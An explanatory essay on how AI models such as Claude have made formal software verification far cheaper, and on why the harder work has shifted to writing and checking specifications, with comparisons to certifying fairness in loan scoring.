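Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying software was the labor of writing proofs. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification far cheaper. Language models' mistakes matter less in proofs than in most writing, because a small checking program rejects any invalid step and the model can try again.

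Within a year, AI had made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a verification company, used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is 900 times as many as for seL4. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

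The specifications took little work to write because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of random data and watch for crashes. The project turned each test into a claim about all possible data up to a certain size. Fairness researchers did much the same when they went from testing the effect of changing the recorded race of a few thousand people to proving attribute-flip fairness for everybody.

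EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check. The proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries and apply to a model of one type of processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that the libraries have no other bugs.

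A library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy this specification unless its test checked the output, much like a college that rejects every applicant. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the remaining errors, called logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules about what a program should do and rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. For instance, a shop's website could show customers each other's invoices without crashing.

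Proving the absence of crashes and memory errors is far more useful than this comparison suggests. Attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a computer, so ruling them out blocks a common route to serious harm. The proof doesn't need to cover everything people want from the library, because users will soon notice if it returns empty files. Unfairness by a lender is harder to notice, since applicants rarely see how it treated anyone else.

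AI can also prove much richer properties if someone has already written them down. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows its data format's published standard, which programmers have relied on since 1996. No comparable document specifies how similar two loan applicants are.

### Checking the specification

Now that proofs take much less work, people who verify software spend more of their effort deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now writing specifications, modelling the software and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this work being difficult, but others report the same thing.

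*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, tried to verify the mathematics in one of its own papers. Claude wrote the proofs, and most of the human work went into the definitions and the statements of the theorems. People had to check by hand whether each statement matched the paper's meaning. They found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the statements easier to review. A mistake in one definition had weakened a theorem, although Claude had proved the stronger version anyway. The project took one to two times as long as writing the paper and uncovered a real bug.

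Leaving this checking to the AI that wrote the proof is risky. In another experiment, an AI agent took 30 minutes to produce a verified program that carries out the 47 basic instructions of a standard processor design. The agent wrote the specification and the proof, and a language model wrote 265 tests, all of which the program passed. If the models had misread an instruction in the same way, the specification, proof and tests could all have agreed and still been wrong. Someone else can at least check the specification against the processor's published manual.

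A formal model may also fail to match the software it describes. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) addresses this for two widely used libraries based on Raft, a method for keeping servers consistent. Researchers had already verified Raft itself, but that doesn't verify every program based on it. Antithesis uses trace validation, which records what the software does and checks whether the formal model allows it. This can expose a wrong model, but it is a form of testing, so it covers only the recorded runs.

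Public descriptions of a proof can be misleading too. In October 2025, Succinct announced a project to verify all the core components of one of its products. Gunton later explained on the Ethereum Foundation's blog that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts, and described known limits and newly discovered gaps. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". When proofs took years of expert work, other experts usually examined the definitions as well, but there are now far too many proofs for that. Naming the property would also help with fairness, because applicants would learn much more from "certified under a metric that treats postcode as a legitimate difference" than from "certified fair".

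Keles also thinks correctness gets harder to define the closer software is to the user. A database has fairly clear rules, while a good user interface depends partly on taste. A better review tool can only help people compare a specification with what they intended, so it can't remove this difficulty. Succinct's staff could settle each problem by going back to their own paper, but two people who disagree about postcodes can understand the lender's metric perfectly and still want different metrics.

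The proof was never the hard part for the two-feature loan score, since anyone can do the arithmetic in a few minutes. Larger networks are harder because the number of cases can double with every neuron, and the new AI-written proofs, which are about ordinary programs, don't change that. If AI also makes proofs about neural networks easy to produce, a regulator could check each lender under 50 metrics instead of one.
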